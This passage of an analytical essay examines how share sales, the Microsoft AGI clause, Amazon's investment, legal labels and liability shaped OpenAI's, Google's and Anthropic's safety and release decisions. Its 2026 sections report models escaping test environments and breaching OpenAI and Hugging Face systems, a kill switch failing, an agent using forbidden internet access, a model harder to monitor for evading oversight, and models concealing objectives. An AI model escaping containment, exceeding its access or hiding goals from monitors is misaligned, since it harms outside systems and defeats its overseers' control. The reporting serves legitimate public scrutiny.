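The exit agreements put a different kind of pressure on departing employees from the one staff felt in November 2023. Owning shares gives an employee a reason to want the company to succeed, whether or not the company tries to exploit it, while a threat to cancel the shares gives the company control over what a particular person says. The threat can be a much stronger incentive. If Kokotajlo's public criticism had reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, which would be a lot for one former employee, he would have lost $17,000 on his shares. Under the exit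 agreement, he could have lost all $1.7 million.

The ordinary incentive and the threat also affect safety in different ways. A wish to see the company succeed may influence the people who test and release models. A ban on criticism affects people who have left, including any who left because they thought the testing was inadequate, and it keeps regulators and the public from learning what those people know. OpenAI could withdraw the threat by writing to former staff, but to remove the ordinary incentive it would have to stop paying people in shares.

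### Share sales since the crisis

OpenAI has let its staff sell far more since then. The table lists four large sales.

| Date | Amount | Company valuation | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed February 2024 | About $1 billion planned | $86 billion | Group led by Thrive Capital |
| Late 2024 | Up to $1.6 billion | $157 billion | SoftBank |
| October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | SoftBank, Thrive Capital and others |
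| August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI |

More than 600 current and former employees took part in the October 2025 sale, and 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to The Cryptonomist's *$6.6B OpenAI secondary share sale values the company at $852B* (2026). Those 75 received about a third of the $6.6 billion, and the other sellers averaged roughly $8 million each.

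OpenAI bought the shares itself in the latest sale, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. Altman had no equity in 2023, and an ownership table that leaked in 2026 still showed none, according to Particle News' *Leak of OpenAI Cap Table Highlights Microsoft’s Big Stake*.

These sales could improve or harm safety. Staff who have sold shares lose less money if an accident happens later, and those waiting to sell have a reason to avoid bad news. But an employee who has sold $30 million of shares can afford to resign over a launch or speak out afterwards. No one has published data on whether OpenAI employees raise more or fewer concerns around a tender offer.

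### The board after restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Ordinary shares replaced rights to capped profits. OpenAI put Microsoft's stake at roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. Critics cited by Fortune (2025) argued that profits meant for charity could now go to investors, founders and employees.

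The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. A safety committee of the Foundation can halt a model's release, and its chair does not sit on the company's board. Investors therefore still cannot outvote the Foundation on a safety decision.

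But the Foundation itself now owns about 22.5% of the company, a stake worth roughly $190 billion at the 2026 valuation, so a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost it about $19 billion. It has promised $25 billion for health research and for helping society cope with AI. The three outside directors who voted to remove Altman had no shares and represented an organisation whose profits were a distant prospect. Their successors can be just as independent personally and still know that a long delay would leave the Foundation with less to give away. Most of them also sit on the company's board, where they must weigh shareholders' interests on matters other than safety.

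The restructuring did little to reduce the kind of pressure that defeated the board in 2023, which came from people without votes. OpenAI has about 4,500 employees, and another company could still offer to hire them if they threatened to leave. The commitments to the attorneys general do give the directors a specific legal duty that their predecessors lacked, which they can cite when they tell staff and investors that a model's release must be delayed.

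## Money and duties that depend on what a model is called

From July 2019 to April 2026, OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft provided that some of Microsoft's rights would end once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI could therefore gain from calling a system AGI, and Microsoft could gain from disputing the label. Safety rules can also give developers a reason to avoid a label, because they may have to publish test results for a "frontier" model but not for a lesser one.

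### Who gained from declaring AGI

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. The contract, which became public as an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had built such a system, and Microsoft would have no licence to it.

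OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI early, which would have let it keep its best technology to itself, while Microsoft stood to gain from a late declaration or none at all. But OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computers, and a doubtful declaration would have put both at risk. The definition was also so vague that a declaration would probably have led to a lawsuit. The clause had a reasonable safety argument too, since it left a non-profit in control of a technology that OpenAI considered potentially dangerous. It would therefore have been hard to tell whether OpenAI had made a declaration sincerely or for profit.

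A 2023 agreement added a financial test. OpenAI would count as having reached AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total, according to a report in The Information quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). Microsoft's profit caps came to $92 billion, so the test roughly ensured that Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay it in full. Wired reported in 2025 that Microsoft also had to agree that OpenAI had met the test.

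This made an early declaration almost impossible for a company that was losing money. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* concluded that OpenAI was more stuck with Microsoft than Microsoft was with OpenAI. The test still left some room for argument, because judging a system's ability to generate profits requires a forecast, and the reported wording gives no time limit. A system that could earn $5 billion a year would pass if OpenAI could count 20 years of profits. The test was useless as a measure of danger, since a model could help someone build a weapon long before it earned $100 billion.

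The clause may have affected what OpenAI published. Wired reported in June 2025 that the company had held back a research paper that sorted AI systems into five levels of ability. Some people familiar with the matter gave the Microsoft partnership as one reason. A public scale could have made it harder for OpenAI to choose when to declare AGI. OpenAI denied that it had withheld the paper to protect the partnership.

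In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Verification would end Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and its access to confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. But according to OpenAI, Microsoft secured a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, wrote that Microsoft appeared to have won substantial concessions.

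OpenAI still had a lot to gain from an early verdict, because it was paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue. If that revenue were $30 billion a year, OpenAI would save $6 billion for each year sooner that the panel's verdict ended the payments. Microsoft would lose that $6 billion but recover about $1.6 billion through its 27% stake in OpenAI, for a net loss of about $4.4 billion. With the panel in place, OpenAI could no longer end the payments just by making an announcement. It is unclear how well the panel would have worked, since neither company publicly named its members.

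The companies abandoned the arrangement on 27 April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The rate is still 20%, but the total is capped at an undisclosed amount, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

| Terms | Who decided | Effect of an early declaration | Effect of a late declaration or none |
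|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | OpenAI keeps new technology to itself but may lose its main backer | Microsoft keeps its licence |
| 2023 | OpenAI, with Microsoft's agreement on the profit test | OpenAI gains, but can hardly pass the test | Microsoft keeps its rights until OpenAI can pay it in full |
| October 2025 | Independent panel | OpenAI stops sharing revenue and Microsoft loses exclusivity | Microsoft collects more revenue |
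| April 2026 | Nobody | None under the contract | None under the contract |

OpenAI never declared AGI while the clause was in force, although for years it had a large financial stake in the label and at least some power over it. The clause probably mattered more as a threat in negotiations. Its removal also allows a before-and-after comparison, which most cases lack. If money had been influencing how OpenAI's executives talked about AGI, their language should have changed after April 2026, when the payments no longer depended on the word but the competition was much the same. The comparison would need care, because talk of AGI also attracts investors and staff.

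### Amazon's $35 billion

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion due by the end of March and $35 billion to follow. Two days before the deal, The Standard carried a report that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI going public or reaching an AGI milestone.

Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026) confirms the part about going public. Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time, but two events would force it to buy them all. One was a formal notice from OpenAI that it planned to list its shares. Amazon would then have to pay four weeks after the notice or five business days after OpenAI publicly filed its Form S-1, whichever was later. The other was a "Mandatory Funding Event", a term whose definition is blacked out in the published version. Amazon would have to pay within five business days of OpenAI's notice of that event. The commitment would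 lapse at the end of 2028, or earlier if the companies ended their commercial partnership.

AGI could be the missing definition, but no public document confirms it. Altman told CNBC (2026) that OpenAI was not making new deals that "stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire took as a signal that AGI was not the missing definition. His answer doesn't settle the matter, because he was ruling out deals that AGI would end, while the earlier report described a payment that AGI would trigger.

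OpenAI eventually received the money without listing its shares. Amazon paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, and gave no reason. The first payment was probably voluntary, because either event that obliged Amazon to invest would normally have required it to buy everything at once. According to 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had met neither condition, and that Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April.

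For a few months, OpenAI could have brought forward up to $35 billion by going public. The incentive was weaker than that figure suggests, because OpenAI had to hand over shares at a fixed price in return and gained only by getting the cash early. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June, but said it had not decided on timing and that "it may be a while" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). A company that urgently needed a listing to collect Amazon's money would probably have shown more hurry. Nothing suggests that the terms changed how OpenAI tested, named or released a model.

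### GPT-4.1, "not a frontier model"

What a model is called can also affect what the public learns about its risks. When developers release a major model, they usually publish a document describing its abilities, safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI calls this a system card and Google calls it a model card. In 2025 no US law required one, so a company that left it out could be criticized but not fined.

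OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model and would not get a separate system card. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, replied that system cards were the industry's main tool for transparency, though he accepted that they were voluntary.

OpenAI's label was reasonable on technical grounds. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, GPT-4.1 solved about 55% of the problems, compared with 33% for GPT-4o, the older model that many developers were using, and 69% for OpenAI's o3. OpenAI released o3 two days after GPT-4.1, with a full system card. Testing o3 would have revealed more about the most dangerous things OpenAI's models could do.

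But OpenAI had not applied this distinction consistently. Two months earlier, it had published a system card for GPT-4.5 that at first also described that model as not a frontier model. A model that is less capable than the best one can still behave worse. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, reported that GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers more often than GPT-4o after both were trained further on insecure code. The security company SplxAI ran about 1,000 simulated cases and found that GPT-4.1 was easier to misuse.

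When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the model introduced no new ways to interact with it and did not surpass o3 in intelligence. OpenAI also launched a web page with safety results for its models, including GPT-4.1, but did not publish a system card.

A real technical difference explains why OpenAI considered GPT-4.1 less risky than o3, but not why it published no system card at launch, since a short card could have made the same point. OpenAI most likely skipped the card for convenience. No known payment depended on the label, and writing up tests it had already run would have cost very little compared with developing the model. If OpenAI had not run the tests, the omission would be more serious, but there is no evidence of that.

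### Gemini 2.5 Pro, "experimental"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, first to subscribers and developers and within days to users of the free Gemini app. It called the release "experimental" and published no model card. Unlike GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro was its developer's most capable model, and it immediately ranked first on the Arena leaderboard.

Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that an experimental release was a way to get feedback before a full launch. She said Google had already tested the model for safety, including by having people try to make it misbehave, and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. In early April, Google moved the model to "preview" and began charging developers for heavier use. It published a six-page card in mid-April. Critics said the card gave too little detail about dangerous abilities,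 and Google later published more. The model became generally available in June.

Google published the card earlier than it had promised, but about three weeks after the public gained access to the model. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments it made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined its models. The company faced no penalty.

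The word "experimental" had little to do with risk, though it may have been accurate about the product, which Google was still changing. A model that gives dangerous instructions is as harmful in a public experiment as in a finished product. A private trial with a few hundred testers would also have provided feedback, while exposing far fewer people to the model. Meta also used "experimental" for the version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for Arena voters.

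Convenience therefore explains the missing card better than any technical difference does. Money probably mattered indirectly, because Google was competing with OpenAI for users and the label let it launch before its paperwork was ready. Google could have finished the paperwork first, but that would have delayed the launch by three weeks, which matters in a market where rivals release new models every month or two. There is no sign that a bonus, share sale or funding deadline depended on the date.

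### What the law counts as a frontier model

Since then, California and the European Union have attached legal duties to some of these labels. Both start with how much computation the developer used to train the model. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later training the developer adds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, one-tenth of California's threshold.

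Engineers often estimate the training computation, C, of a standard language model as

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. It would be above the European limit but well below California's, which it would not reach without about 83 trillion tokens.

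Renaming a model does not change this calculation. A developer near a limit might still train a slightly smaller model or choose a favourable way to count, and outsiders would struggle to check because companies rarely publish N and D. Computation is also an imperfect guide to ability. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than to train the weaker GPT-4.5.

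Names and categories matter more for a developer's legal duties. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, which gives it a reason to describe an upgrade as minor. The law's definition of deployment excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. A company could try to use that exception for a public release by calling it experimental, though a court might not accept that millions of ordinary users were given access mainly to evaluate the model. The European rules leave less room for this because they cover models that a company supplies commercially, even if it charges nothing. The European Commission's guidelines also treat a developer's later versions of a model as part of the same model, even if they have new version numbers.

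A developer whose model is above the European limit must notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer can argue that the model is unusual and does not pose systemic risk, but the Commission may disagree. The Commission can also classify a model below the limit as posing systemic risk. If the classification stands, the developer must test the model for systemic risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

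SB 53 relies more on companies' own labels. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. The company decides which abilities count as high risk and which safeguards they require, then classifies its own models under those rules. The law makes these voluntary promises enforceable, but this also gives companies a reason to promise little or word their promises loosely.

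### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it had no proof that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, soon alleged that the release broke SB 53.

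According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could work by itself for long periods. OpenAI admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the rule in the safety report published with the model.

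OpenAI also said it was confident that it had obeyed the law. It said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests and that internal experts agreed. But OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that it had no definitive way to measure that kind of autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supported SB 53, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state has not announced a penalty over the release. Even if the Midas Project is right about the framework, OpenAI could cite a provision in the law that excuses incorrect statements about compliance if they were reasonable at the time and made in good faith. That provision would not excuse a failure to follow the framework itself.

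OpenAI's choice of the High label led it to restrict some cybersecurity uses and delay full access for developers, which is evidence that it did not simply pick the least burdensome classification. Anthropic also gave itself an unwelcome label when it said in an amended Form S-1 in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

The second classification, on autonomy, is harder to defend, because OpenAI announced its narrower reading of the rule on the day it needed that reading to launch. There may have been a real technical difference between a model that was good at hacking and one that could carry out a long plan by itself. But OpenAI could have amended the framework earlier, when the change would have looked less like an exception for one product. Convenience best explains the timing, and competition added pressure not to wait, because Anthropic released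 Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day.

The possible fine under SB 53, at most $1 million per violation, was too small to have much influence. If the extra safeguards would have taken a week, and each week of delay cost OpenAI $20 million, launching without them would have left it $19 million better off even after the maximum fine for one violation. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more, and the Commission gained the power to impose them in August 2026. For a company with $30 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is $900 million, so a 2.3% chance of paying it would outweigh the same $20 million gain.

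## OpenAI's hurried launch of GPT-4o and its slowdown of 2026

In May 2024, OpenAI rushed the safety tests of a new model, GPT-4o, to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen. In August and September 2026, it stopped training some of its most capable models and delayed two releases. By then, investors valued the company at about ten times as much as in 2024, and Anthropic had become a stronger rival. This suggests that larger financial stakes don't always make a company hurry.

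### Nine days of testing

OpenAI announced GPT-4o, which handles speech and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski (2024) later reported in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (The Washington Post) that some safety staff had felt pressured to rush new tests for catastrophic risks. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. One employee said, "We basically failed at the process."

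OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on its safety process, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team said the tests had taken one week, which was enough time to complete them but not the best way to work.

Seetharaman (2024) reported in The Wall Street Journal's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* that staff had nine days for safety testing and that executives wanted to launch before Google's event. Staff worked 20-hour days, and their results suggested that the model was safe enough, but they could not double-check them. People familiar with the project said a second analysis, after the launch, found that GPT-4o was more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. The system card OpenAI published that August rated persuasion a medium risk, which its rules permitted. Outsiders cannot resolve this conflict without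 seeing the second analysis.

No known payment depended on OpenAI launching GPT-4o on 13 May. Employees had completed one share sale in February, and the next came late in the year. Google's conference explains the date much better, so the case mainly supports the hypothesis that competition matters more than any particular financial stake. OpenAI had already got publicity ahead of Google when, in June, it postponed GPT-4o's new voice feature by a month, partly to make the model better at refusing certain content.

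Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in the week of the launch. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). His complaint covered several years, not GPT-4o's tests in particular. Altman and Brockman answered that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI and that they took the risks seriously, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*.

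Testing later became even shorter. Criddle (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that staff and outside testers now had days to examine models, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers of o3 had less than a week. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests faster. If so, the number of days is a poor measure of thoroughness, although automated tests are less likely to find a danger that nobody has thought to test for.

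### From the July incident to Astra's release

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models when they escaped from their isolated test environment. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A research model that OpenAI did not plan to release was mainly responsible. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

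OpenAI was also preparing to release a model called Astra. Early tests suggested that it might reach "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 21 July | Disclosed that its models had caused the Hugging Face breach |
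| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and slowed its release |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical but said its safeguards were good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations |
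| 20 September | Began an 11-day halt after another model escaped |
| 28 September | Delayed the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives a score for its results. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had used the time to strengthen its research systems against escapes and to monitor more of its models' activity. The new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

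These were safety decisions, because OpenAI used the delay to change how it trained and tested its models. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test modelled on the July incident and run without OpenAI's usual safeguards. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, targeted off-limits systems in 56% of attempts, while Astra did so in none. But OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

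Astra's own delay was short, at most 27 days. That is the time between OpenAI's first warning, which Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported, and the release to selected organisations. The delay was this long only if OpenAI could have launched Astra on the day of the warning.

OpenAI had less choice about slowing down than its announcements might suggest. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development of a Critical model until it had worked out further safeguards, and that the company had never before paused development over safety. The commitment, which required no sacrifice when OpenAI made it, therefore seems to have constrained the company somewhat even once keeping it became expensive. OpenAI could have tried to avoid the rule by waiting for conclusive proof that Astra was Critical, but it slowed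 down when it could not rule this out.

Anthropic faced the same competition. Yet it said that month it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Competition alone therefore cannot explain why OpenAI paused. The July incident and the framework are better explanations, and OpenAI also faced resignations and public warnings from former researchers.

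The framework had nevertheless become more permissive since GPT-4o. Fortune (2025) reported that until April 2025 OpenAI had said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk. Its revised rules allowed it to release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards. OpenAI justified Astra's release by saying that its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and did not use its exception for dangers that a rival's model already poses.

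### The second halt

On 20 September a research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted a chatbot on the internet. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026). The procedures OpenAI had described in August called for staff to stop a run within 30 minutes of the most serious alerts unless they could establish that the alarm was false.

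Although OpenAI considered this incident less severe than earlier ones, it halted training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models for 11 days. It explained its new containment system and the return to training on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also linked the halt to the September escape.

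OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised actions. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that researchers had raised the concerns behind the delay. Most of OpenAI's researchers own shares, so owning a stake in the company evidently does not always lead people to favour a quick release. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when a cautious decision would have made a good impression.

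### What OpenAI had at stake

OpenAI was growing fast, but in the third quarter of 2026 it made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). A company losing that much needs investors to believe that its next models will sell, which gives it a reason to release them quickly.

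Astra was OpenAI's answer to Anthropic's Claude Fable. Willison noted in *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI charged developers the same price as Anthropic, and that Astra appeared to beat Fable on most of the benchmarks OpenAI reported. Every week of delay gave Anthropic more time to sign up customers who might otherwise have chosen Astra. Constellation Research said in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI had already fallen behind its rivals' pace of releases.

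OpenAI's IPO plans created less pressure. It had filed confidentially in June but had set no date, so a delay of a few weeks did not threaten a deadline. Amazon had also agreed to provide the rest of its money without waiting for a listing.

The August share sale, in which OpenAI bought about $7 billion of stock from its staff, is a better test of the first hypothesis. Employees about to sell had a reason to want good news and to delay bad news. OpenAI announced its slowdown in the same month, which is evidence against the idea that the sale controlled the timing. The evidence is weak because OpenAI may have set the share price before it knew about Astra's test results.

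### Whether the September halt was costly

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities. In their post, *People must remain in control of the future*, they also credited commercial competition with driving progress. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes their claim that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

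They had a reason to emphasise that cost, because a larger sacrifice strengthened their argument that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind competitors. Altman had made a similar point before the halt, saying that a shift towards safety would be costly but would help maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). OpenAI would benefit from that confidence too, which might offset part of the cost.

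The halt did not interrupt sales. ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer API kept running, according to the Chinese newspaper report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026). The cost therefore had to come from idle equipment, diverted staff and delays to future models.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. Suppose the halt delayed the next model by the full 11 days, and that this model would have raised revenue by 10%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, or $137 million a day, so the delay would have cost

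$137 million × 10% × 11 ≈ $150 million.

That is a significant sum but only 0.3% of a year's revenue. The cost would be higher if customers switched permanently to a rival during the delay, and lower if OpenAI's researchers had other useful work to do.

OpenAI was also short of computing power. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because Astra was so heavily used. A company that is turning customers away loses less when a better model is late, and it might be able to use some of the idle training computers to serve existing customers.

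Anthropic was also moving more slowly. 北京商报 reported that it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training after its own models escaped from test environments. OpenAI therefore lost less ground than it would have if its main competitor had carried on as normal.

The best evidence for Altman and Brockman's claim comes from the following two months. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue hardly changed between late September and late November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI said it was still growing rapidly. By mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

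But an 11-day halt in training is unlikely to explain two months of flat revenue, because a model usually earns nothing until it goes on sale. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra probably did more immediate damage, since it kept a nearly finished product off the market. Altman and Brockman were probably right that the September halt had a cost, but the public evidence suggests it was modest.

### What traders expected

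Prediction-market traders expected the August slowdown to be short. After OpenAI announced it, they still put a 59% chance on Astra's release by 15 September and about 72% by the end of that month.

The limited release on 3 September would not have settled a contract that required public access. But OpenAI had promised Astra to paying ChatGPT customers within days, and those customers were evidently using it heavily by 11 September, so traders who bet on either deadline were right.

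One launch cannot establish that 59% was the correct probability. A common way to score a forecast is to count a release as 1 and square the difference between that and the forecast, so that a lower score is better. The September forecasts score

(1 − 0.59)² ≈ 0.17 for the 15th

(1 − 0.72)² ≈ 0.08 for the end of the month.

Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The traders did better than that, but it would take many launches to distinguish skill from luck.

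The prices show what traders believed about OpenAI. They knew it had a nearly finished model, a strong rival and a rule that allowed release once the safeguards were ready, and they concluded it would probably release the model soon. They could have reached the same conclusion with a few thousand dollars at stake or a few million.

A high price does not mean that traders as a group wanted an early launch. When one trader buys a "yes" contract at 59 cents, another takes the opposite side for 41 cents. If the model comes out in time, the first gains 41 cents and the second loses 41 cents. Before fees, traders as a group gain nothing from either result, whatever the price.

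A trader could have put pressure on OpenAI only if the trader had some influence over Astra's release or someone at OpenAI changed the schedule because of the price. There is no evidence of either. OpenAI also had less reason than Apple to worry about disappointing the public, because it had no publicly traded shares that could fall when it missed a date.

### Liability as a reason to wait

Legal liability for harm gives a company a financial reason to be cautious. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The allegations are unproven.

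American courts often ask whether a careful company would have taken a precaution. Judge Learned Hand gave a famous version of the test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average:

c < dH

Here c is the cost of the precaution, d is the reduction in the chance of an accident, and H is again the harm to outsiders.

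Suppose an 11-day halt costs $150 million and cuts the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. An accident would cost the company $5 billion and outsiders $50 billion. The halt prevents $500 million of expected harm to outsiders, so a court using Hand's test would expect the company to halt. Without liability, though, halting saves the company only $50 million on average, which is less than the halt costs. The halt becomes profitable if the company expects to pay more than a fifth of the outsiders' losses, because its expected saving then exceeds $150 million.

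California's claim depends partly on what OpenAI could have foreseen. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and some forbidden internet access. OpenAI says the leaders who responded to a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the May findings were. The state could argue that OpenAI had enough information to prevent the breach, and OpenAI could reply that nobody had yet connected that information.

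After July, OpenAI would have found it much harder to call a similar accident unforeseeable. Its expected liability for the next escape therefore rose long before California sued, which may help explain why it halted training in September over a less serious incident. The lawsuit came too late to have caused either pause. It is unknown whether OpenAI's executives considered legal risk, and companies rarely publish their lawyers' advice.

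OpenAI was able to strengthen its safeguards without admitting that it had been negligent. California's rules of evidence generally prevent a plaintiff from using later safety improvements to prove earlier negligence. Without such a rule, a company that expected to be sued might hesitate to fix a problem.

Antitrust law can also discourage competitors from being cautious together, because it restricts agreements between them. A plaintiff could argue that a joint pause deprives customers of better products. Siddiqui reported that in September Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. TechSpot says that his support for Amodei's call to slow down had already helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit. OpenAI could halt its own training without that legal risk, but it alone would then be at a competitive disadvantage.

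## Anthropic's stock-market listing and its training delay

OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when it halted training in 2026. Anthropic's shares had been trading for 11 days when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The shares opened about 7% higher that morning. The price had been swinging widely and investors had other news to react to, so the rise may not have been a response to the delay. If investors were rewarding the delay, the stock market might help make AI companies cautious.

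### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that some of its people share this concern.

Some of the warnings are about models' abilities improving faster than safeguards. Anthropic says its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It warns that its ability to measure alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as intended, "may decline as a result". Its models also write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, which a misaligned model could undermine. If Anthropic is right, its test results will become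 less useful for deciding when to hold a model back, while those decisions become more important.

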